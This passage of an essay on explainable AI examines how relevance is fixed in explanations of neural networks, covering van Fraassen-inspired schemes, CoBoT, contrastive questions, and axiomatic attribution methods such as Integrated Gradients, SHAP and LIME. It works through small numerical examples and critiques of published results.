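The designer receives $N$ and $R$ and must invent $E$. Naik and Turán borrow their version of $R$ from Boniolo, who adapted van Fraassen's theory to biology. In that version the core of an answer must be valid and plausible in the questioner's context, whereas van Fraassen required it to be true. Naik and Turán add that $R$ need not be logical or causal and that "no notion of truth is involved". Their $R$ is therefore at least as unrestricted as the one Kitcher and Salmon attacked.

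Their first example concerns Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. A program can use one to calculate how likely a hypothesis is, given some evidence. The diagram is fairly easy to read, but people untrained in probability find the calculation hard to follow. In 2017 Timmer and colleagues published an algorithm, intended for forensic use, that turns the calculation into arguments. Here $N$ is the Bayesian network, the input is the evidence, $R$ is implication within a formal theory of argument, and $E$ is Timmer's algorithm, so somebody who asks "why?" is asking for arguments.

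But this $R$ came from logicians, not from the people who would use the explanations. Naik and Turán report that the algorithm's rule for deciding which arguments survive attack does not match experimental findings on human reasoning particularly well. Researchers concluded from one of those experiments that domain knowledge is also needed.

The second example is GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019. It explains graph neural networks, which chemists use to classify molecules represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Given a molecule and the network's output, GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that has high mutual information with the output. Roughly, this means that knowing the part removes much of the uncertainty about the output. For Naik and Turán, the explanation is a subgraph and $R$ is the relation of being a subgraph.

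That relation excludes answers that are not part of the molecule, but little else. A graph with 15 links has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ sets of links, and each set gives a subgraph that the relation allows. The size limit and the mutual-information score, which both belong to $E$, select one of these subgraphs. So a chemist who asks for "the relevant part of the molecule" has settled only the form of the answer, while whoever wrote the scoring rule decided which part counts as relevant.

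Naik and Turán's own experiment shows how far a specification can shape the result. They labelled a graph positive if its radius was at most 2, meaning that every other node is within two steps of some central node. A natural explanation of a positive label is a spanning tree, a set of links that joins the centre to every other node in at most two steps. GNNExplainer, which looks for subgraphs of limited size, would not normally return one, because the tree must grow with the graph. So they kept its scores for the links but used the scientist's interest in the radius to change the last step, which selects links by their scores. For a graph with 10 nodes and 15 links, the new version found a suitable tree.

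The tree proves that the graph has a radius of at most 2. It is weaker evidence about the network, because every graph that should be labeled positive contains such a tree, whatever the network relied on. If the network had learned to count links instead, a program designed to look for short spanning trees could still have found one. The link scores come from the network, so they provide some evidence about it, but the published example doesn't separate their contribution from that of the selection step. Naik and Turán say that the experiments are ongoing and that they still need to find out how robust the explanations are when the label depends on more than the radius.

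They acknowledge that the scheme is incomplete, writing that the "can is kicked down the road" because the user now helps state the problem. They mention the complaint that van Fraassen never specified what counts as a relevance relation, but they don't try to answer it. They point out, however, that AI can set a lower standard than philosophy, since an engineer needs a useful notion of explanation, not one that captures every case of explanation and nothing else.

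They also expect that getting $R$ from the user may be difficult. They recommend the scheme for science, medicine and forensics, where people already have a rough idea of what an explanation should be. Chemists, for example, could use their existing query languages for molecules to ask for properties such as two copies of a structure lying far apart. In fields like these, the discipline has already restricted relevance before the user talks to the designer, much as Lloyd and Anderson thought accepted science should.

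If a user specifies that only the Danube's course is relevant, the designer could satisfy her with a program that prints the same sentence about the river for every input. Naik and Turán have one ground for rejecting this program, which is that they also want $E$ to be an accurate local proxy for the network, one that matches the network's behaviour near the input in question. The sentence about the river cannot be used to predict that behaviour. This requirement does restrict relevance, but it does not come from the user.

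### CoBoT and its borrowed notion of relevance

Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, think that Naik and Turán left out a crucial part of van Fraassen's view, which is that people draw explanations from a theory they have accepted. Their algorithm, the Constructive Box Theorizer or CoBoT, builds a "theory" of a black box out of rules. It processes one input at a time:

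1. The network classifies the input.
2. An attribution method scores each feature for its part in that output.
3. CoBoT keeps the features with the highest positive scores, up to a maximum number $k$ that the user sets.
4. Using only those features, it draws a box, which is a range of values for each feature, and labels the box with the network's output.

A box works as a rule, such as "if feature 3 lies in this range and feature 6 in that one, the network outputs class 2". If a later input falls in a box whose label differs from the network's output, CoBoT breaks up the box and rebuilds it from the inputs it contained. It merges neighbouring boxes of the same class if the merged box would not overlap another. The rules therefore agree with every output observed so far.

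Agreement alone would not be enough, because a set of rules could reproduce the network's outputs while using features that the network ignores. CoBoT guards against this by selecting features with the attribution method. In effect, $R$ is the relation of having a high score under that method. Müller and colleagues call the choice of method "equally pragmatic", since attribution methods often disagree and no principled way exists to decide which is correct.

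They compared two methods on three small networks. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. On the Abalone data set, with at most two features per rule, the rules built with LIME correctly predicted the network's output for 91% of new inputs, and those built with Integrated Gradients did so for 87%. LIME used 6 different sets of features and Integrated Gradients used 18. The two methods must therefore have selected different features as relevant for at least some inputs, yet both sets of rules predicted well.

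On another data set, Breast-w, LIME gave no feature a positive score in 56% of cases, which left CoBoT with nothing to build a rule from. Müller and colleagues remark that an output with no supporting features makes no sense, and that the user is free to switch to Integrated Gradients. Switching is sensible engineering, but it lets a user change what counts as relevant because the first choice produced no rule.

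The best Abalone result from Müller and colleagues gives reason to doubt their claim that predictive accuracy also reflects whether the rules follow the network's actual reasoning. They base the claim on the fact that each prediction goes through the attribution method. With up to four features per rule, LIME's rules were right 98% of the time, using 12 sets of features and only 13 boxes. At least 11 of the 12 sets must then have had a single box, and so a single label, which means that LIME's choice of features almost determined the label. But CoBoT uses attributions for the class that the network has already output, so LIME was given the label before it chose the features. An attribution method that merely encoded the label in its choice of features could score just as well.

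### Dog rather than cat

Naming a contrast demands less of the user than writing a specification, since she only has to say what she expected. Suppose a classifier has two features, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 for the image in question, and three classes:

$$S_{\text{dog}} = 2a + b, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 2a, \qquad S_{\text{wolf}} = a + b$$

Dog has the highest score, 3, and each of the others has 2. The scores are simple sums and both features equal 1, so measuring a feature by its gradient or by its contribution to the score gives the same number here.

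| Question | Quantity to explain | Part due to $a$ | Part due to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why dog? | $2a + b$ | 2 | 1 |
| Why dog rather than cat? | $S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}} = b$ | 0 | 1 |
| Why dog rather than wolf? | $S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{wolf}} = a$ | 1 | 0 |

Feature $a$ is the main part of the answer to "why dog?" but no part of the answer to "why dog rather than cat?". Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the dog and cat scores by 2 each and leaves dog ahead by 1, while setting $b$ to 0 produces a tie. If the alternative is wolf, $a$ and $b$ switch roles.

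The same example shows a weakness in CoBoT. Müller and colleagues include a procedure for contrastive questions, which finds the nearest box with a different label, but it searches only boxes built on the features that the attribution method chose for the actual output. With one feature per rule, that feature would be $a$, so CoBoT would explain why the output was "dog" and not "cat" by comparing the two classes on the one feature where their scores don't differ.

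Several attribution methods also often fail to distinguish between classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports a test of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and both highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of the method highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, applied a range of widely used methods to competing labels for the same image and found that many still gave nearly identical maps for the different labels.

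Williamson and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the methods' reliability, but the two-feature classifier suggests some caution. The correct scores for $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 1 for dog, and 2 and 0 for cat, so $a$ is the brightest feature in both maps. Two classes that share most of their evidence should have similar maps. The maps mislead a user who reads either one as the answer to a contrastive question.

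One remedy is to differentiate the probability of a class instead of its raw score, since the softmax already compares each class with the others. If dog and cat were the only classes, the probability of dog would depend on $b$ alone. With wolf added, $a$ and $b$ come out equal, because cat and wolf are equally strong rivals. Wang and Wang proposed such weighted class-contrastive explanations in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, thought the 2022 paper's value lay in showing that starting from the probability yields such an explanation. They were less impressed by the evidence that it beat the alternative. Wang and Wang had judged every method by its effect on the class probability, and a method that differentiates that probability would obviously do well.

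### Lipton's difference condition

Subtracting one score from another works for a classifier with numerical outputs. Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* gives a more general account that also covers systems such as planners. It builds on the *difference condition*, in which the philosopher Peter Lipton requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

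He states the condition in terms of causal models of the kind that Harding and colleagues use. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variables, the actual values and some alternative ones, that meets five requirements:

- the actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact;
- the foil is false;
- in some hypothetical situation the alternative values would be at least part of a cause of the foil;
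- no variable has the same value in both halves of the pair;
- the pair leaves out no further variable that meets the other requirements.

His example is a program that classifies arthropods by looking up five features in a table.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
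| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "unknown" for any combination not in the table, so changing any of a bee's five features would change the output, which makes all five causes of the output "bee". Only the stinger and the wings help explain why the output was "bee" rather than "fly", since bees and flies share the other three features. Miller proves that changing all the cited differences together turns the fact into the foil. Removing the stinger and two wings changes the output from "bee" to "fly", while making only one of these changes gives "unknown".

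He also discusses questions about two events that both happened, such as why the program labelled this image "bee" but that one "fly". An engineer might ask such a question when an updated network gives a different output for the same image. The answer may then cite a change in the functions rather than in the input. If the foil is impossible, as when somebody asks why the program didn't output "crab", no difference can answer the question, and the right reply is that the program has no such output.

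Miller's full definition also requires the answer to tell the questioner something she was unsure of. If she can already work out the missing values from what she knows, no answer counts as an explanation for her. The test therefore depends partly on the questioner's background knowledge, as van Fraassen would want.

Miller uses a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern, and notes that one could substitute another and keep the rest of the account. The contrast then filters whatever counts as a cause under the chosen definition.

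### Testing maps against the question

Image classifiers rarely come with a causal table, so researchers have applied the idea directly to saliency maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions a map can be used to answer along two axes. The *reference frame* is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The *granularity* is either a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). A map that highlights fur texture may help explain why the network chose husky over shih-tzu but be useless for explaining why it chose dog over cat.

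Elisha and colleagues produced contrastive maps mostly by running existing attribution methods on a different quantity. For two classes, they used the difference between the scores, as in the dog and cat example. For groups, they added up the members' scores before taking the difference.

They also devised four measures of faithfulness, three for contrastive maps and one for pointwise maps of groups. For each, they blacked out the brightest 10% of the pixels in a map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the network's probabilities. If a map explains "sports car rather than convertible", blacking out its bright pixels should shift probability from sports car to convertible. They tested five attribution methods on each of four networks, using three sets of photographs. The alternative class was always the network's second choice from the same group.

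On one standard network, ResNet-50, with photographs from the ImageNet collection, the scores for contrasting two classes were as follows:

| Attribution method, run on the score difference | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 |
| SHAP | 15.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers of the network, always came first on all four new measures. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop it. With ResNet-50, it came third on CDROP, an older contrastive measure, and the researchers took this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. They may be right, but a reader with no stake in the method could also conclude that the measures capture different things.

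The results don't show that a contrastive map answers a contrastive question better than an ordinary map does. Elisha and colleagues tested each measure only with maps of the matching type. They never ran an ordinary "why sports car?" map through the test for "sports car rather than convertible", which would have been the natural way to test their proposal.

They also infer from higher scores on two of the measures that groups are easier to explain than single classes. One of those measures is the average drop in probability over a group of at least five classes. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average drop cannot exceed 20%, yet the reported values reach 46. The published numbers must be on some other scale, so comparing them across measures is unsafe and the inference is hard to accept as it stands.

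### Does a contrast restrict relevance?

Miller credits the philosopher Germund Hesslow as apparently the first to argue that the contrast itself determines what is relevant. Suppose a barn burns down after somebody drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen and dry hay also caused the fire, but barns that haven't burned down contain them too. Compared with those barns, only the cigarette makes a difference. The arithmetic of the dog and cat scores limits relevance even more strictly. Citing $a$ to explain why the network output "dog" rather than "cat" is a mistake, and can't be defended as a matter of different interests.

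Dennis Temple argued, on the contrary, that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a longer statement. Lipton replied that the two call for different answers. Somebody who knows only that the insect has four wings can explain why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", but not why it output "bee", because she doesn't know the other four features. Lipton seems right, but this shows only that the two questions differ, not that the contrast limits which relations may count as relevant.

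A theorem of Miller's supports the same conclusion. He argues that the contrastive causes of P rather than Q are the same as the ordinary causes of P once we assume that exactly one of P and Q had to happen. On this account, a contrast adds a background assumption but does not change the relation between cause and effect.

Kitcher and Salmon's horoscope example shows that specifying a contrast is not enough to constrain relevance. Their question about Kennedy's death already had an explicit contrast class, and the stars still counted as relevant. Miller's account does exclude the horoscope, but only because it requires explanations to cite causes. A questioner who is free to choose the contrast can often choose the answer too. If she wants $a$ to be the explanation of "dog", she only has to ask why the classifier output "dog" rather than "wolf". A classifier with 1,000 labels gives her 999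 single alternatives to choose from.

So a contrast is useful once something else has fixed the relevance relation, but it does not fix that relation itself. Even with an explicit contrast, sensitivity and contribution can diverge for a difference between two scores, as they did for the single score of the two-pixel classifier. The five methods tested on ResNet-50 likewise answered the same contrastive question in five ways. In a deep network, few pixels will affect two scores by exactly the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other usually changes the ranking of the pixels without excluding many of them.

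This freedom is also explicit in more recent work. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the difference between two class scores among concepts extracted automatically from the network's internal representations. Even with both classes named, the researcher has to choose between the concepts of the actual class, those of the alternative, and a shared set. She also has to choose a baseline, a reference set of concept values from which to measure each concept's effect, and this introduces a second contrast that the user didn't ask for.

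Leaving relevance to the questioner also assumes that she knows enough to ask for what matters. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, say that an explanation should resolve the questioner's "conundrum", the gap between what she expected and what happened. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a loan. When she asks why, the bank replies that she earns €50,000 a year and would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000. The reply is true, fits the contrast between refusal and approval, and tells her which belief to revise. But it may also be true that a man with her salary would have got the loan.

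Both facts distinguish being refused from being approved, so the contrast gives no basis for choosing between them. Asher and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that an adequate explanation must also expose biases that could harm the person who asked. An applicant who doesn't suspect that her sex played a part has no reason to include it in a specification, so someone else has to make sure the answer mentions it.

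## Fixing relevance by axioms: Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

An applicant can't ask about a reason she has never suspected, so some researchers have tried to decide what is relevant without relying on her questions. They set conditions, called axioms, that any acceptable set of scores must meet no matter who is asking, and then look for methods that satisfy them. If only one method did, machine learning would have the kind of relevance constraint Kitcher and Salmon asked for.

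Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that showed whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the network or the test itself. Altering the highest-scoring pixels, as Elisha and colleagues later did, may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the class score may fall for that reason alone. Checking whether those pixels lie on the object is also unreliable, since the network may have learned to use the surroundings.

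### Conditions on the scores

Sundararajan and colleagues score the features of an input $x$ by comparing it with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they use a completely black picture. Their main axioms are these:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the output never depends gets zero.
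- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates the first half of sensitivity. For example, a one-feature model's output might rise steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stay at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature zero attribution, even though only that feature could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

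Suppose an engineer feeds the Danube's water level into an image classifier as an extra input, and the classifier never uses it. Any method that satisfies the second half of the sensitivity axiom gives the water level a score of zero, regardless of what the person asking wants to know.

Another axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same outputs, however differently they are built. One network might multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ directly while another computes $\tfrac14[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2]$, which always gives the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could produce either version by accident, so the scores should not depend on it. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), some well-known methods fail this condition, including layer-wise relevance propagation.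 But the axiom excludes a sensible question as well as bad answers, because an engineer debugging the second network may want to know about the squaring.

*Integrated Gradients*, one of the two methods that CoBoT used, satisfies all of these axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the amount that feature changed:

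$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature model, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, as completeness requires. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line.

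A straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. Other routes give different scores that still satisfy completeness, sensitivity and linearity, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among single routes only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. Later work derived the same method from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this agreement in the method's favour but points out that each result rests on assumptions, because it fixes the class of admissible methods and the path in advance.

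### Shapley values and LIME

One of those assumptions is that a method follows a single route. An average over several routes can satisfy all the axioms too, and one such average is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in payoff when she joins, and average over all possible orders. For a model with $n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

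$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they start from the same baseline. One example is the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems "somewhat subjective".

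Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. They start from a different set of conditions. *Local accuracy* is close to completeness. *Missingness* gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input. *Consistency* requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of the other features. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three conditions, given a choice of what it means for a feature to be absent.

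Lundberg and Lee also related Shapley values to LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain one output, LIME makes many copies of the input with some features switched off. In an image, it switches off a patch by replacing it with the average of neighbouring pixels. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs for these copies, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as scores. Lundberg and Lee derived the only weighting for which this procedure yields Shapley values. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had chosen their weights by rule of thumb, and the resulting scores can violate local accuracy or consistency.

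### The same output divided five ways

A small model shows how much the axioms leave undecided. Let $F = x_1x_2$, and let both features equal 1, so the output is 1. If the features can only be 0 or 1, $F$ is the logical operation AND, which outputs 1 only when both features are 1.

The gradient of $F$ is $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$, and both equal 1 here. The common shortcut of multiplying each gradient by its feature's value therefore gives 1 for each feature. These add up to 2, twice the output, so the shortcut is not complete.

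Integrated Gradients follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline (0, 0). The slope for each feature grows from 0 to 1 along this path and averages one half, so each feature scores 0.5. Each feature's Shapley value is also 0.5, because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added contributes 0, since it is multiplied by zero, and the second contributes 1.

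With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature never changes, so it scores 0 and the second gets all of the attribution. This doesn't violate symmetry, which applies only when the baseline gives the two features equal values.

LIME gives yet another answer. Suppose each switched-off feature multiplies the weight of an altered copy by $w$. Without LIME's usual complexity penalty, the best-fitting linear model gives each feature a score of $1/(1+w)$, which is about 0.67 when $w = 0.5$. As $w$ approaches zero, the score approaches 1, the same as for gradient times input. When $w = 1$, the score is 0.5, the same as for Integrated Gradients.

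| Method | Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 1 | 1 |
| LIME with $w = 0.5$ | (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley | (0, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All of these numbers are correct descriptions of how $F$ behaves, and the last three rows satisfy every axiom on the list.

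The last row's baseline has the form $(0, t)$, and from any such baseline both methods give the scores $(1+t)/2$ and $(1-t)/2$. Any two numbers that add up to 1 are therefore the scores for some value of $t$. With $t = 3$, the scores are 2 and −1. This is close to Kitcher and Salmon's trick of building a question to fit an answer, except that here the total is fixed and only its division between the inputs can vary. A real network may allow less freedom than a product of two numbers, but the axioms don't guarantee this.

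### Choosing the baseline

A defender of Integrated Gradients would reply that nobody would choose (0, 0.8) as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, but every baseline in the family just described meets that condition. They add that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. Otherwise it could be a photograph of a microscope that an adversary has altered very slightly to score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would pick up traces of the altered picture.

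"Absence of signal" probably excludes (0, 0.8), but applying it requires knowing what the features mean. In photographs, a black image and an image of random noise both lack objects. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges. But the formula multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline every perfectly black pixel scores zero. If the photograph shows a black dog, much of the dog may get no credit for the output "dog". In a loan application, it isn't obvious whether absence would mean an income of zero, the average income or the income at which the bank starts to approve loans.

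The baseline is much like the contrasts of the previous section, except that it is an alternative input rather than an alternative output. The scores 0 and 1 correctly answer "why is the output 1, when it is 0 for (1, 0)?". If the baseline is (0, 0) instead, the scores should be 0.5 and 0.5. The axioms constrain the scores once the questioner, or more often the programmer who set the default, has chosen the baseline.

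SHAP averages over data instead of using a single baseline, but this still requires a choice. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, and ignores postcodes. The half of applicants with high incomes all live in the north of the city, and the other half live in the south. The average output is 0.5, so a high-income applicant's output is 0.5 above average, and SHAP has to divide that difference between income and postcode.

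When a feature is missing, Lundberg and Lee take the output to be the average over cases that share the known features. The postcode determines the income, so the two features score 0.25 each. The alternative is to fill in the missing feature at random from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Income then scores 0.5 and postcode 0. Lundberg and Lee treat this as a simplifying assumption that speeds up computation, but it changes what the scores measure. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes needs the second pair of scores, because the first pair measures what a postcode reveals about the model's output. Both pairs meet the three conditions, each under its own definition of a missing feature.

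### Questions the scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods do not in general support predictions about the effect of changing a feature. People often make such predictions, for example that earning more would help an applicant whose income has a high positive score, or that changing a feature with a score of zero would do nothing.

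A user might want to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. She sees only the scores and can use any rule to decide. Her rule has one chance of being right when the output would rise and another when it would fall, each calculated for the model least favourable to her. If she tosses a coin, both chances are 0.5. If she always says "raise", they are 1 and 0. Both rules give a sum of 1, and by the theorem no rule can give a higher sum when the method is complete and linear.

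Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the small range of values the user is asking about. It also requires the class of models the user might be facing to include models that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends on its own function alone.

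The proof relies on completeness making the scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, which can be far from the input. In an example with one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both, even though model A is rising at $x = 1$ and model B is falling. In general, one can keep any behaviour near the input and change the function elsewhere to produce any score.

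The product $x_1x_2$ shows the same thing for scores of zero. The output is 1 at both the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (1, 1), and both methods give each feature a score of 0. Yet raising either feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.1.

One could object that the theorem concerns the worst case. Many different networks fit any short summary, and training may not produce the worst-case ones. One of the two answers Bilodeau and colleagues give is a proof about a simple family of curves with one randomly drawn coefficient. They show that for suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases.

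They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. For twenty test examples per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, up or down, and recorded the network's output. Then they checked whether attribution scores could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. On some of the tabular data sets, plain gradients and LIME did much better, though they satisfy fewer of the axioms.

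On images, every method performed close to chance. But each feature was a single pixel, and few people who look at a saliency map want to know what a slight change to one pixel would do. The results on tabular data are stronger evidence, since a loan applicant may well want to know whether a somewhat higher income would help.

Their example from medicine is a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this inference is not guaranteed to hold. Their theorem covers features with a continuous range, but a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, so the theorem applies less directly here than they suggest. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative effects can cancel in a Shapley value as they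 do in the product.

Their remedy is to define the task first and then query the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within a certain range, one can try values in that range and see whether the output changes. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate how many trials this takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when the feature varies by 5%. By their formula, five random trials find such a dependence with a probability of 92% and never give a false positive. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together, and they calculate that ten pixels that might form a watermark would take about 20,000.

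The remedy requires the questioner to choose the relevance relation herself, and she still has to know which features to ask about. But it makes her question definite enough for an answer to be wrong.

### When the scores conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how practitioners use these methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

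One of them described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against, and called this "a clear disagreement". The methods may not disagree if they use different baselines. Suppose an applicant has missed two payments. Her record pushes towards refusal compared with a baseline of no missed payments, but towards approval compared with an average of four. Both statements can be true of the same model.

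Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four data sets. One contained records of 4,937 criminal defendants, each with seven features and a label of high or low risk of reoffending. On this data set, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature and the second measures how much the feature contributed, two quantities that differed for the two-pixel classifier in the first section.

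Agreement also depended on feature size. For photographs divided into large segments, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model because each method has more difficulty finding "the true explanation". But the methods divide the output differently even for a function as simple as the product $x_1x_2$.

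In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants' data and said which they would rely on. When they chose a method, their reasons fell into three main groups:

- a third of the time they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published;
- 32% of the time they said that its result matched their intuition;
- 23% of the time they said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

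They picked SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86%) gave responses that showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve them. That is a small group, but their reasons suggest that hardly anyone asked which question each method answers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement between explanation methods as a goal, and describes a way to train networks that makes the amount of disagreement adjustable. This can make a network easier to describe consistently, which may be useful. But it changes the network that was supposed to be explained, and it doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

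Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend agreement between methods as evidence. They borrow the biologist Richard Levins's idea that a result deserves trust when several methods with different flaws all produce it. Because all the methods may be wrong together, they first require each one to give consistent results across related cases. Their argument requires the methods' errors to be independent, but attribution methods often rely on the same calculations. For a purely linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are algebraically identical. Their agreement would then show that the model is linear, without giving independent support to any one method.

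*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a conflict that remains even if everyone uses the same method. Suppose two features nearly always match, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then put a different feature first for each model. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be unfaithful to one of them, unless it declares the two features tied and so no longer orders every pair. The argument takes four lines and has been verified by a proof-checking program. The conflict matters most to people who want to learn about the world, or about training in general, from whichever model they trained. Someone who asks why one particular network gave one output doesn't need a ranking that also fits other equally accurate models.

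### AND, OR and exclusive OR

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested 14 attribution methods on problems where the researchers could work out which inputs the right answer required. They built 21 data sets from the logical operations AND, OR and exclusive OR (true when exactly one input is true), and added irrelevant inputs. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained for checks. They then examined whether each method scored every input needed for the answer above all the irrelevant ones.

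No method did this consistently. Among networks that classified perfectly, Integrated Gradients did best, but in 25% of cases it scored some needed input below an irrelevant one. SHAP failed in 40% of cases and the worst method, GradCAM++, in 53%. These are best-case figures, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of reading negative scores and kept, for each method, whichever worked best on this measure.

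They also hid every input that scored no higher than the top irrelevant one and trained new networks on the rest. Depending on the method, the new networks were on average between 22 and 54 percentage points more accurate than the remaining values could logically allow, so they must have been using the pattern of gaps. The selection of inputs therefore contained information about the answer, a possibility that also cast doubt on CoBoT's accuracy.

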